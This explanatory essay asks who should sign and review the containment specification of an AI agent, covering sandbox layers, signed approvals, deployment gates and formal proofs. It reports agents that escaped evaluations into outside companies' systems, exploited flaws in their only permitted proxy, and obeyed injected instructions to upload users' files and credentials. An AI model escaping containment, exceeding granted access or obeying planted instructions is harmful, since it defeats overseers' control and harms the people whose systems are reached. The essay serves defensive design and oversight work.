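# Who should sign and review the containment specification of an AI agent

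## What a containment specification says and who could sign it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks an action, carries it out through software tools, reads the result and picks the next action. It may write and run code, open files or send messages, often for hours with nobody watching each step. A containment specification is a written statement of what the agent may access and do, which controls enforce those limits, and who can stop it. Someone has to approve the specification before the agent runs, and the obvious candidate is the developer, the company that built the agent and the environment it runs in. It remains unsettled whether the developer's approval is enough or whether a colleague, a committee or an outside organisation should also review and sign.

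The question became pressing in 2026, after agents at several AI companies left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Observer's *Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton Call for A.I. Safeguards* (2026) reports that about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, signed an open letter on 13 October calling for an international body to set containment standards. The article, written by someone who advises companies, also complains that businesses have no agreed view of what proper oversight of an agent looks like. The official guidance supports this complaint. Government agencies published advice in the autumn on limiting and testing agents, but as of December 2026 no published standard appears to name the people who must sign the limits. Discussion of who should sign therefore relies mostly on proposals, with a few company practices for comparison.

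### Agents, sandboxes and the way out

Engineers usually run an agent's actions inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that keeps the agent away from everything else on the machine and the network. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, it runs the code they write in a sandbox that limits access to external systems (AISI, *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*). Some sandboxes are containers, which share the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. Others are virtual machines, which have their own kernel and are harder to break out of.

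The sandbox is one part of what engineers call the harness. For testing, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) defines the harness as all the controls, tools, monitoring and supporting infrastructure that manage, constrain and observe an agent's activity.

Outbound network access, or egress, is the agent's ability to send traffic out of the sandbox. A sandbox with no network connection is the easiest to reason about, but it is useless for many jobs. A coding agent, for example, needs to download software packages. Operators therefore open one or two routes and block the rest. The list of permitted destinations is called an allowlist.

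Agents need containment even when developers train models to behave, mainly because training makes a bad action less likely but leaves it possible. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that on one benchmark of prompt injection (hidden instructions planted in material that an agent reads), attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into the company's coding agent, which sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 repetitions. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have prevented this, through a network rule that blocked the transmission or a file boundary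 that kept the credentials out of reach.

### The specification and its neighbours

The safety configuration is easy to mistake for the containment specification. It consists of the network rules, permissions, credentials and monitors that put the specification into effect. If the specification says "the agent may reach the package mirror and nothing else", the configuration includes the firewall rules, name-lookup settings and proxy options meant to enforce that line. An engineer who opens a port to debug something changes the configuration but not the specification. The resulting gap between the two is called configuration drift. Cryptographic signing can make this gap visible because it ties an approval to one exact version.

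*Containment Verification* (2026) treats the same distinction mathematically. It models the AI as an oracle, a procedure that may return any action, so the proof needs no assumption about how the model behaves. An abstract machine represents the specification of a safe boundary, and a concrete machine represents the software meant to implement it. The proof matches every step the concrete machine can take to a step the abstract machine permits. If every step matches, the software enforces the boundary for every output the AI could emit. The proof can still succeed, however, when the specification permits an action it should forbid.

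A containment specification also differs from a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the company's newly introduced processes. A containment specification can be part of the evidence for a safety case. The specification sets the limits, and the safety case has to show that they suffice for this model and this task, and that they hold.

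Documents close to a containment specification exist under other names. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes the limits on a coding agent and the failures they should prevent, such as an agent reading a password file "to save you a step". It also explains how to permit another host without breaking the conditions the existing layers were meant to maintain. *Behavior Cert*, from the security vendor Wallarm, comes closer still. It is a signed, machine-readable declaration of the tools an agent may call and the data it may touch. However, it is one company's format and declares intended behaviour, so a full specification would need more, above all about who can stop the agent.

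On 16 October 2026, the US standards agency NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies ask operators to define intended security boundaries and a scope of actions for each agent. This is nearly a request for a containment specification, but it doesn't include a signature.

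### What belongs in the document

The most useful public vocabulary for the technical parts comes from the developer georgebuilds, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open project of March 2026 that is still at version 1.0 and awaiting community review. It divides a sandbox into seven layers:

- compute isolation, which separates the agent from the host machine;
- resource limits on processor time, memory, disk and duration;
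- the filesystem boundary, which settles what the agent can read, write and delete;
- the network boundary;
- credential management, which settles whether the agent can see passwords and keys;
- action governance, meaning rules about what the agent may do with the access it has, such as a ban on deleting live databases;
- observability and audit, the record of what the agent did.

A strong lower layer does not provide the protections of the layers above it. An agent in an excellent virtual machine with an open network connection can still use a single request to send out every secret it finds.

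Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4. The project's scoring document, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, defines the scores by who could get around the control.

| Strength | Name | Meaning | At the network boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing enforces a limit | Open internet access |
| 1 | Cooperative | The agent's own process can ignore or reverse the limit | A proxy setting that a program may disregard |
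| 2 | Software-enforced | The agent cannot get around it from inside; the operator can reconfigure it from outside | A separate proxy that receives all redirected traffic |
| 3 | Kernel-enforced | The operating system's core enforces it, and even the operator cannot weaken it during the session | A kernel-level traffic filter |
| 4 | Structural | The thing to protect, or the route to it, is absent from the sandbox | No network device at all |

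A second score, on a scale of 0 to 3, measures how fine the control is, from an on/off switch to rules that inspect each request. Any escape hatch caps a layer's strength at 1. The scores show where a "sandboxed" product is strong and where it is weak. For example, georgebuilds gives the commercial sandbox E2B a 4 for compute isolation but a 1 for credentials, because the agent can read the secrets freely.

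The taxonomy has limits that matter to anyone asked to sign a specification relying on it. Its scoring document treats scores based only on documentation and source code as preliminary, and advises hands-on tests for any claim of 3 or above. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, a software vendor, notes that nearly every published score rests on documentation. He still likes the scale, but points out that no layer covers what happens after containment fails, and that the audit layer measures whether logs exist but not how fast a warning reaches a person.

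A good score also does not make a permitted destination harmless. The allowlist for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, included Anthropic's own servers because the product could not function without them. A malicious file contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account on those servers, which the network control allowed, as designed. Anthropic now treats an allowlist entry as granting access to every function reachable at that address, so a specification should list the permitted functions beside each host.

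So the specification needs the taxonomy's seven layers plus two parts that the taxonomy leaves out. The first is stop authority, which covers who may halt the agent, on what grounds, and what happens automatically. The NIST practices call for shutdown policies that cover unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that go down or are tampered with. The second is a statement of how capable the model is assumed to be. The taxonomy excludes the reasons an agent might attempt something harmful, which is reasonable for comparing products, but a specification has to address capability because controls that stop one model may not stop its successor.

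### An example on one page

The following specification is invented and simpler than a real one would be. A coding agent takes a cybersecurity test in which it receives copies of flawed programs and must write code that exploits the flaws. It may connect only to one package mirror, a server that provides copies of public software packages. The scores on the right come from applying the taxonomy's tables to each line.

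| Part | What the specification contains | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Each run gets its own small virtual machine, which the host destroys afterwards | 4 |
| Resources | Fixed processor, memory and disk allocation; 12 hours at most | 4 |
| Files | A fresh disk with the exercise folder; no folder from the host | 4 |
| Network | The host's kernel redirects all traffic to a gateway. The gateway passes download requests to the mirror and drops everything else, name lookups included. The mirror fetches missing packages from the public internet | 3 |
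| Credentials | None in the virtual machine; the gateway adds a read-only key for the mirror | 4 |
| Permitted actions | Any program inside the virtual machine; package downloads; no uploads to the mirror | 2 |
| Logging and monitoring | The host copies every command and request to a store the agent cannot reach; alerts go to the engineer on duty within five minutes | 2 |
| Stop authority | The engineer on duty may stop any run without asking the project lead; runs stop by themselves if the monitor goes silent | no layer |
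| Capability assumptions | One named model, with its usual refusals switched off. The agent cannot find and exploit an unknown flaw in the virtual machine software, the gateway or the mirror. Approval lapses when the model changes | no layer |

This sandbox is respectable by the taxonomy's standards. The data theft test, as TechRadar describes it, requires a score of at least 2 on files, network and credentials, which the example easily meets.

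It also has an obvious weakness. The mirror is a computer connected to both the agent and the internet, so an agent that took control of it would be online even while every firewall rule worked as written. The layout is realistic. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) describes an OpenAI case in which agents found previously unknown flaws in the package-registry proxy that was their only permitted way out.

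The whole example depends on its last row. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy recognised this difficulty early, in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017). They searched a public database of software flaws and found that every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they looked at had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. They divided containment into light, medium and heavy, and classed virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes as light, suitable for weaker systems but unlikely to hold a superintelligent one. The same virtual machine therefore gets the taxonomy's top score but falls into their lowest category. Both ratings can be right, because the taxonomy grades the kind of barrier, while Babcock and colleagues considered what system might be behind it. A reviewer has to consider both the barrier and the system it contains.

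### Four possible signatories

Signing here means that a named person or body records approval of one exact version of the specification. There are four kinds of possible signatory, and the differences between them may not be clear from a job title.

| Signatory | Employer | Who pays | What they can see | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the specification | The developer | The developer | Everything the project has: code, settings, logs, model | Can hold back a run; answers to nobody else on the point |
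| Peer safety reviewer | The developer, outside the project | The developer | The document and, if the company allows it, the settings and logs | Only if a company rule grants one |
| Internal review body | The developer; directors may sit on it | The developer | What the project team submits, and what the body thinks to ask for | At some companies; elsewhere the body gives advice |
| Outside reviewer | An audit firm, an evaluator or a government institute | The developer, a customer, a funder or the state | What a contract or a law opens up | Only if a contract or a law grants one |

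If only the author signs, the specification is self-certified. A peer safety reviewer is a qualified person in the same organisation who did not write the specification and does not own the project. An internal review body is a standing committee. OpenAI has two, a Safety Advisory Group and, above it, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to release. However, it says only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which is a different safeguard from requiring the group's signature on every decision.

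Outside reviewers vary most. In late 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study or test AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, they may receive unreleased versions of models, source code, training data, access to monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers responsible. An auditor who reads a document off-site sees far less. Some of the work may make them embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside the developer's premises and systems for a period. However, the terms ITPro describes concern access and reporting, and a right to inspect does not include a right to refuse approval. Independence is a matter of degree here too. Goodfire is a separate company, but its work is primarily for OpenAI's own researchers.

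An organisation's role can change. AISI is an outside reviewer when it examines a company's model, but it writes the limits when it runs an agent in its own test environment. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI had to pause its highest-risk cyber evaluations in 2026 after agents acted against real people. A government institute that runs agents needs a second reader for its specification as much as a company does.

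### What a signature can assert

Someone who signs the example page could be making any of three claims, and people arguing about who should sign often confuse them.

The signer may assert that these limits, if they hold, are adequate for this agent and this task. Making that claim takes skill in attacking systems and a view about what the model can do. In the example, the signer would have to judge whether the agent could break the mirror.

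The signer may instead assert that the running configuration does what the document requires. Checking this takes access more than judgement. Somebody has to log in, read the rules and confirm that an attempt to reach a forbidden address fails, so a person who has seen only the document cannot honestly sign for it.

The remaining possibility is that the signer accepts the risk. No specification removes all danger, so somebody with authority over the run has to declare that whatever danger is left is tolerable and take responsibility for that decision. An outside evaluator can advise on the decision but is badly placed to make it, because they neither own the project nor control what happens next.

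Failures of adequacy and of match look different afterwards. Anthropic's upload to a permitted server was an adequacy failure because the configuration followed a design that was wrong. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that in other tests, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left Anthropic's machines connected to the live internet while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. That was a failure of match, which even a careful reading of the specification would not have exposed.

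The NIST practices cover all three claims but don't separate them. External auditors and evaluators help assess the controls, which mostly addresses adequacy. Before a restart, operators validate that monitors, allowlists and shutdown mechanisms function, which addresses match. Runs begin only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk, which is acceptance. On this reading, the guidance already divides the work among several parties, but it doesn't call for any of them to sign a particular document.

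### Where the positions part

Some people would let the developer certify alone, some want a second signature from inside the company, and others want one from outside. They mostly agree about what a good specification contains but disagree about three matters of fact.

The most basic question is whether a separate reviewer finds what the developer misses. Babcock and colleagues cite Schneier's Law, which says that anyone can invent a security system he can't break himself, and conclude that good security needs time and "careful review by many independent experts". The counterargument is that the developer knows the system far better than any visitor and can test it continuously. OpenAI, for instance, has teams of its strongest models try to escape its research environment. The value of a separate reviewer depends largely on where the flaws are. A second reader could spot the mirror's double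 connection by reading the specification, but an outsider with a week's access might miss an unknown bug in the mirror's software, just as the author did.

Reviewers also may not stay both independent and competent. All the internal signatories are paid by the company whose run they might delay, and an outside reviewer on contract may hope for the next contract. Requiring reviewers to have no ties to developers would exclude many of the people who understand these systems best, because they work for the developers. There is little evidence on this from AI, and most of the available evidence comes from older industries.

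Last, review has to keep pace with changes to the system being reviewed. Anthropic's engineers write that twelve months earlier they would have rejected a level of access for Claude that is now routine inside the company. Under the example's terms, a new model cancels the approval, and a busy laboratory may change its settings far more often than its models. One danger is delay. OpenAI says its new requirements slow its releases, but presents the delay as worthwhile. Hasty review may be the greater danger. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approved roughly 93% of its permission requests, and paid less attention the more requests they saw. Approving a prompt is a much smaller act than reviewing a specification, so the comparison is loose, but a reviewer who must sign forty revised versions a week will probably develop much the same habit.

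## How a signature is tied to the configuration that runs

An approval is worth little unless it refers to one exact text and the agent can't start under any other. Software companies already use tools for this when they sign programs before installing them. Applying those tools to containment specifications is still mostly a proposal, although two research prototypes from 2026 implement parts of it.

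### From a page to a signed record

Whoever writes the specification for the coding agent that may reach only a package mirror has to use a canonical form, with fixed rules for order and spacing, because the signing tools compare bytes. Otherwise, two files with the same rules in a different order would count as different specifications. The file also can't contain references whose targets can change. If the model line is "latest version", or the network line points to an allowlist stored elsewhere, somebody can change what the specification permits without editing the file.

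A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The fingerprint of a specification with bytes *S* is *h* = SHA-256(*S*). Changing one character of *S* gives an unrelated *h*, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint.

The signers then sign a short record that contains *h* and the facts that the approval depends on.

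| Field | In the example |
|---|---|
| Specification | The hash *h* |
| Settings | A hash of the gateway, mirror and monitor settings |
| Environment image | A hash of the disk image from which each virtual machine starts |
| Model | The exact version, including the fact that its refusals are off |
| Role | Author, project lead, peer safety reviewer or outside reviewer |
| Claim | That the limits are adequate, that the settings match them, or that the remaining risk is acceptable |
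| Expiry | A date 30 days ahead |

Each signer has a private key, which nobody else should hold, and a public key, which anyone may have. The signer signs the whole record with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature was made with that private key for exactly that record. The specification already names the model, but the record repeats the version so that a program can compare it with the model it is about to load. The record also has a claim field, so different people can sign for different claims.

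The signatures can use the existing file formats of in-toto, an open-source framework for signing the steps by which people produce software. Xygeni's *Attestation format* describes its layers: an envelope carries the signature, a statement ties it to a particular file, and a predicate holds any other data the signer wants to include. The role, claim, model version and expiry date would go in the predicate. CNCF TAG Security's *in-toto security self-assessment* explains that another in-toto file, the layout, defines the steps and who may carry out each one. A layout for containment could have one step for each claim and name the people allowed to sign it.

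### Two signatures out of three

A deployment gate is a program that must approve a launch before the machines will start the agent. Simple ones exist. Clausner (2024) mentions Binary Authorization, a Google tool that verifies that trusted authorities have signed a software image. A gate for containment specifications would have more to check:

1. Hash the specification, settings and image as they stand on the machines, and compare the results with the signed record.
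2. Compare the model about to load with the version in the record.
3. Verify every signature, and discard any from an expired or revoked approval.
4. Count the remaining signers and check their roles.
5. Start the agent, or refuse and log the reason.

If the gate can't complete a check, it should refuse. Otherwise an engineer in a hurry, or an agent, could get past the gate by breaking the check.

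Suppose the company requires two of three signatures, at least one from outside the project. Counting the signatures is routine. The signature check in in-toto's *Metadata Model* succeeds only if signatures match a set number of different public keys. But the rule's effect depends heavily on who holds the three keys.

| Holders of the three keys | Pairs that open the gate | Who can block a launch alone |
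|---|---|---|
| Author, project lead, peer safety reviewer | Author and peer; lead and peer | The peer reviewer |
| Author, peer safety reviewer, outside reviewer | Any pair | Nobody |
| The same three, but one signature must come from outside the company | Author and outside reviewer; peer and outside reviewer | The outside reviewer |

Replacing the project lead with an outside reviewer takes away the peer reviewer's veto and gives the outsider none, because the author and the peer can launch without the outsider. A company could truthfully announce that an outside organisation is one of its three signatories and still overrule it every time.

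One person can also control more than one key. SLSA is an industry framework for protecting software from tampering. *Threats and mitigations*, from an early version of SLSA, describes someone who proposes a change from one account and approves it from another. Its remedy is approval from two different trusted persons. The gate therefore needs a register that links each key to a named person and a role, and someone has to keep the register accurate.

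### One edited network rule

Suppose the agent's task needs a tool that the mirror doesn't carry, and an engineer wants to allow one code-hosting site for the afternoon. Adding the site to the specification changes the file's hash. The old signatures still verify against the old record, but that record no longer matches the file, so the gate blocks the next launch until two people sign the new version.

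She might instead log in to the gateway and add the rule there. Signing the specification alone would not catch this configuration drift, because *h* stays the same and every signature remains valid. The settings hash helps, provided the gate reads the rules back from the live gateway. A stored copy of the approved rules would pass the check even if the gateway were running different ones.

Comparing the hashes only at launch is also not enough, because a run in the example can last 12 hours and a check at the next launch doesn't affect a run already under way. Something outside the agent's reach has to repeat the comparison during the run and stop the run if the hashes differ.

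The hash also covers only what someone chose to include. If it leaves out the mirror's software, an upgrade that breaks the mirror's restrictions will go unnoticed. Some failures don't change the hash even when it covers the affected software. OpenAI's agents exploited unknown flaws that were already in their package proxy, so a signature over the proxy's exact bytes would still have verified.

### What security standards already require

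A second signature applies separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive operation so that abusing it takes at least two people. NIST's *SP 800-53 Revision 5.1*, a large catalogue of security controls, includes this principle as control AC-5, under which an organisation lists the duties that need separating and sets access rights accordingly. For instance, NIST says that staff who administer access controls shouldn't also administer the audit functions. In the example, the engineer who manages the gateway shouldn't be able to edit the store that records what the gateway did.

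Control CM-3 requires the organisation to review each proposed configuration change for its security effects, approve or reject it, and keep a record. Two enhancements to the control come close to describing a deployment gate. One uses automated tools to block changes until the designated approvals arrive, and another triggers an automatic response, such as halting the system, when a change is unauthorised. A further enhancement puts security representatives on the body that decides on changes.

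CM-14, as reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *CM-14 Signed Components*, requires an organisation to block installation of chosen components unless it has verified a digital signature made with a certificate it recognises. The guidance is written for software and firmware, such as patches and device drivers, so a company would have to extend the practice to a file of network rules. According to Cloudaware's *CM-14 Signed Components (H)*, the US government's programme for approving cloud services allows hashes or self-signed certificates where signatures are unavailable. For containment, a bare hash would be a poor substitute because it can show that a file hasn't changed but not who approved it.

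These controls support a second signatory but don't specify who it should be. Each organisation decides which duties to separate, who approves changes and which certificates count. That may be reasonable in a catalogue meant for every kind of organisation, but it means a developer could comply with all three controls by having the project lead's deputy sign with a company certificate.

For software signing, SLSA (2025) added a Source Track in version 1.2, covering threats that arise while people write, review and manage source code. According to SLSA's *What's new*, Level 2 focuses on history and provenance, and Level 3 on continuous enforcement of technical controls. Similarly, in containment, a log of rule changes is useful after an incident, while an enforced rule might prevent one. In an earlier planning note, SLSA (2025) also considered letting a producer attest to two-party review as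 a separate claim. A developer could use such a claim to publish evidence that two people reviewed its network layout without publishing the layout itself.

### Two prototypes for agents

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon team's system for running agents. The system ties a person's approval of a Makefile, which lists the commands that build a program, to exact bytes. An agent may edit a Makefile, but only a human can "bless" it. The blessing command hashes the Makefile, the files it includes by literal name and the scripts its commands call, then stores the result where no agent session can write. L3M runs the Makefile only while those bytes stay the same, so after any edit a human must bless it again. L3M also accepts no arguments from the model when it runs the file.

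Hashing the scripts as well as the Makefile is worth copying. If only the Makefile were hashed, a reviewer could approve one harmless line, "run build.sh", and the agent could then rewrite build.sh without invalidating the approval. The coding agent's specification depends on the mirror's settings in the same way, so they should be hashed too.

Eisenach and colleagues compare the design to a computer memory rule that lets a program write to a region or execute it, but not both. In their version, one party writes, a gate approves the exact bytes, and another party executes them but cannot change them. They acknowledge that L3M enforces a human's choices but cannot ensure that those choices are good. If a person gives one agent access to both private source code and any internet host, L3M allows it.

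In *ContractWarden*, another prototype (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes a contract that assigns each listed file or folder one of three rules: allow, deny, or "no egress", which lets the agent read the material but cuts off its network access afterwards. A human makes the final choice for every item. At launch, the system creates the agent's process but keeps it from running while it installs the contract in the operating system's kernel and reads the installed rules back. The process starts only if every step succeeds.

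The no-egress rule also follows the data, so if one process reads a restricted file and passes the contents to a second through a supported channel, the second loses network access too. Cui and colleagues ran 19 security tests 30 times each, and all 570 runs gave the required result. One test introduced six invalid or broken set-ups, and the task did not start under any of them. The protection slowed file-heavy workloads by about 12 to 13% on a virtual machine and 36 to 62% on a physical one.

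This is decent evidence that a machine can enforce the contract a person confirmed. It is weaker evidence about agents in practice, because the team derived the tests from its own threat model and did not measure human confirmation. Cui and colleagues say that confirmation settles who authorised the boundary, but not whether the judgement was right. The prototype also doesn't support allowlists of network destinations, so it couldn't enforce the coding agent's mirror-only rule.

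### When an approval stops counting

A signature stays mathematically valid forever, but an approval shouldn't, so the record needs an expiry date and the gate needs a list of revoked approvals. Expiry is easy to add, and a sample program for in-toto sets its layout to expire after 30 days. Revocation takes more thought, because withdrawing one signature may not stop the agent. A signer may want to withdraw after learning of a flaw in the gateway, or someone may have copied a signer's key. If the rule requires any two of three signatures and all three are on file, one withdrawal leaves two, and the agent keeps running. If a reviewer is supposed to have a veto, the rule has to state that their withdrawal stops live runs as well as future ones.

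In ContractWarden, a new restriction takes effect on a running task, but removing a rule doesn't restore network access to a process that has already lost it. A containment specification could sensibly work in a similar way, with permissions withdrawn immediately but added only at the next launch.

A drawback of strict hashing is that correcting a typo voids every signature, just as opening the firewall does. Companies would need review tiers, partly to limit the staffing cost and partly to keep reviewers from signing by reflex. Here is one possible scheme for the coding agent.

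| Change | What it requires |
|---|---|
| New model version, destination or credential; less logging; slower alerts; weaker stop authority | All signatures lapse, and the full two-of-three rule applies |
| Security patch to the disk image or the mirror, with the rules unchanged | One reviewer from outside the project checks it and signs |
| Shorter runs, a smaller disk, a destination removed | No person; a program confirms that nothing has widened and signs the new hash |
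| A different engineer on duty | Nothing, because the specification names the role |

The engineer who makes a change shouldn't decide its tier, since almost any change looks minor to the person waiting for it. L3M offers a model for this by computing how much review a tool needs from the effects the tool can have. The system won't start if a tool is declared more reversible than its effects allow. L3M also rejects any request to give a new agent permissions beyond those of the agent that created it. Edits to a specification could be checked the same way, with no human review needed if the new permissions are a subset of the old ones.

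That test works for access but is less reliable for everything else. A seemingly safe change, such as removing a destination, would silence the monitor's alerts if they were sent through that destination. Changes to logging, monitoring and stop authority should therefore also require human approval.

Security patches are the hardest changes to fit into a signing process. If a company waits for a signature before applying one, a known vulnerability stays open, but if it skips the signature, unreviewed code becomes part of the containment boundary. The best it can do is probably to pause the agent until the reviewer has signed, which is manageable for a test but very disruptive for a product with customers.

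### What a proof can replace

Reviewers could do less checking by hand if software proved that the settings match the specification. *Containment Verification*, from May 2026, did this for PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework that passes the action a model chooses to the code that performs it. The proof uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. PocketFlow's interface had just four kinds of action, and the proof showed that the agent can read files only under a set workspace folder, call only tools on an allowlist, and take no more than a fixed number of steps. Dafny then compiled the verified program into the Python code that runs.

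Checking each path through the program took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds. A developer could repeat the check after every edit, which no human reviewer could match.

The result depends on an assumption called effect exclusivity, meaning that everything the agent can do to the outside world must pass through the verified interface. The proof does not cover flaws in the operating system or the Python runtime, or network connections that the agent can open by another route. According to the paper, including a general command shell in the interface reduces the guarantee to whatever that shell permits. The coding agent in the example may run any program inside its virtual machine, so its reviewers would learn very little from a proof of this kind and would still depend on the virtual machine and the gateway.

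The experiment also produced a specification that passed every check and was wrong. Language models wrote the formal specifications in four runs over two agent workflows. The second workflow handled information for which the safety template had no matching field. When the model could see the program's code, it left the nearest field empty. The safety condition applied to every entry in that field, so with no entries it was trivially true. Dafny accepted the proof and all three of the project's quality tests passed, but the effect involving that information went unmonitored.

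So a proof can replace much of the work of checking the match, for the software it covers. Somebody must still judge whether the proved rules are the right ones and whether they mention every effect that matters. To catch the problem in the faulty specification, a reviewer would have needed to ask what the agent does and then look for it in the rules, which takes knowledge of the task more than skill with proofs.

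### Who holds the keys and the gate

The measures described so far protect against mistakes, agents and, to some extent, a rogue employee, but much less against a developer that wants to launch. A developer that controls every key can sign as the outside reviewer, and one that controls the gate can change which keys it accepts or start the agent on machines without one.

The existing tools have explicit trust assumptions. L3M trusts the human who sets the original permissions, and ContractWarden trusts both the human and the privileged software that installs the contract. The in-toto specification assumes that the project owner arranged the steps so that review is meaningful, and that no two developers collude. It also excludes flaws that a person introduces by accident while following every step. These assumptions are reasonable for a company protecting itself, but poor for an outsider who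 wants to know whether the company kept to its own limits.

Several measures would make a signature bind the developer more firmly. Outside reviewers can generate their own keys and keep them on their own hardware, and changes to the gate's list of accepted keys can require their signature. Signatures can also go into a public log. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, issues short-lived certificates tied to a person's login and records each signature in a log that anyone can inspect and nobody can rewrite undetected. An investigator could later use the log to establish which version people had signed and when. The log needs to hold only hashes, so the developer wouldn't have to reveal its network layout.

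A log can't show that the signed version was the one running. Some server chips can sign a hash of the software they started, which gives an outsider evidence about that machine but not about machines the developer didn't mention. To check those, the reviewer needs access to the developer's launch records and computing accounts, and the right to inspect them without the project's permission.

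## The case for certification by the developer

Independent keys and inspection rights take time to set up and give outsiders access to sensitive systems, so a developer can reasonably ask why it needs them. One responsible person at the company could instead sign the containment specification and answer for the result. Few people defend that arrangement outright, and no company appears to have published an argument that it alone should sign. The case therefore has to draw on what companies and trade associations have written against mandatory audits, which demand more of a developer than a second signature on one document.

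Much of that writing concerns Illinois's Senate Bill 315, now law, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology firms, asked the governor to veto it. *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), from the trade association NetChoice, calls the audit rule impossible to meet. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, testified for the bill. OpenAI has since backed a federal audit requirement, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. These positions don't settle who should sign a containment specification, because a company can support a yearly audit and still be the only one to approve its agent runs.

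### Knowing the system

The engineers who wrote the specification know why each rule is there and which rules have failed before. They are also the first to learn when a model changes. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had a critical level of hacking ability. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, and it then extended its monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools. An outside reviewer would have needed the same test results on the same evening to react as fast.

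Anthropic made a related argument in a 2024 letter about SB 1047, an unsuccessful California bill that would have created a state agency for frontier (the most capable) AI models. The company's leaders had spent months drafting its own safety policy, the letter said, but applying it to a first product launch still "uncovered many ambiguities". If the people closest to the technology couldn't write good rules without first trying them out, a state agency might well require measures that don't work.

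That experience also counts against letting authors approve their own documents. People read their own writing with their assumptions already in mind, and a colleague might have found some of those ambiguities before the launch. OpenAI's monitoring is a more serious example. The people who ranked the risks knew the system as well as anyone, but their ranking left a gap. The company had concentrated monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and left some other uses of tools unmonitored. In July 2026 its agents escaped during an evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI now also requires monitoring for evaluations in which its stronger models use tools.

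Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the company ran the evaluation without adequate protection that it already had. The claim rests on OpenAI's own retrospective tests, so outsiders have little way to check it unless the company shares them.

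### Forty changes a day

A more practical objection is that settings change too often for anyone outside the project to keep up. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), who runs a firm that sells AI assessments, welcomes a new service that combines an established audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. A laboratory that changed its settings 40 times each working day would make about 2,600 changes between one test and the next.

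Suppose somebody did review every change. The number of full-time reviewers needed would be the number of changes a day, times the share that need review, times the hours per review, divided by the eight hours in a working day. The illustrative figures below assume 40 changes a day, with each review taking two hours for a reviewer who knows the system and four for one who knows it less well.

| Share of changes needing review | Reviews a day | Reviewers needed at two hours each | Reviewers needed at four hours each |
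|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| 25% | 10 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 10% | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5% | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Ten full-time reviewers would be hard to justify for one project, but if only 5% of changes need review, four hours a day is enough. The objection therefore depends mostly on how many changes a company can safely exempt, for instance by letting a program approve those that only narrow the agent's permissions.

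The table makes review look slightly faster than it is, because it leaves out waiting. Suppose one reviewer gets two changes a day, each needing two hours. If requests arrive at random during working hours, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of one hour before the review starts, so a change takes three hours on average. If the share rises to 10%, the reviewer has no slack and the queue keeps growing. A company would need spare capacity or a backup reviewer.

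Exemptions are also sometimes wrong. If the program mistakenly exempts one in a hundred of the other 38 changes, nearly two changes a week that needed a reviewer will go live without one. That is still far better than having nobody check any of the 40, but somebody ought to examine a sample of the exempted changes.

No developer appears to have published how long its staff take to review a containment change. The closest figures come from OpenAI. After the July escape, it reviewed its research workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" from the security work, and estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model use being monitored.

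Those costs come mostly from rebuilding and monitoring, so they don't measure the burden of requiring a signature. They do suggest that skipping review can also cause delays. Two weeks is much longer than a three-hour wait, but OpenAI was also responding to the evidence about Astra, and a second signature might not have prevented the escape.

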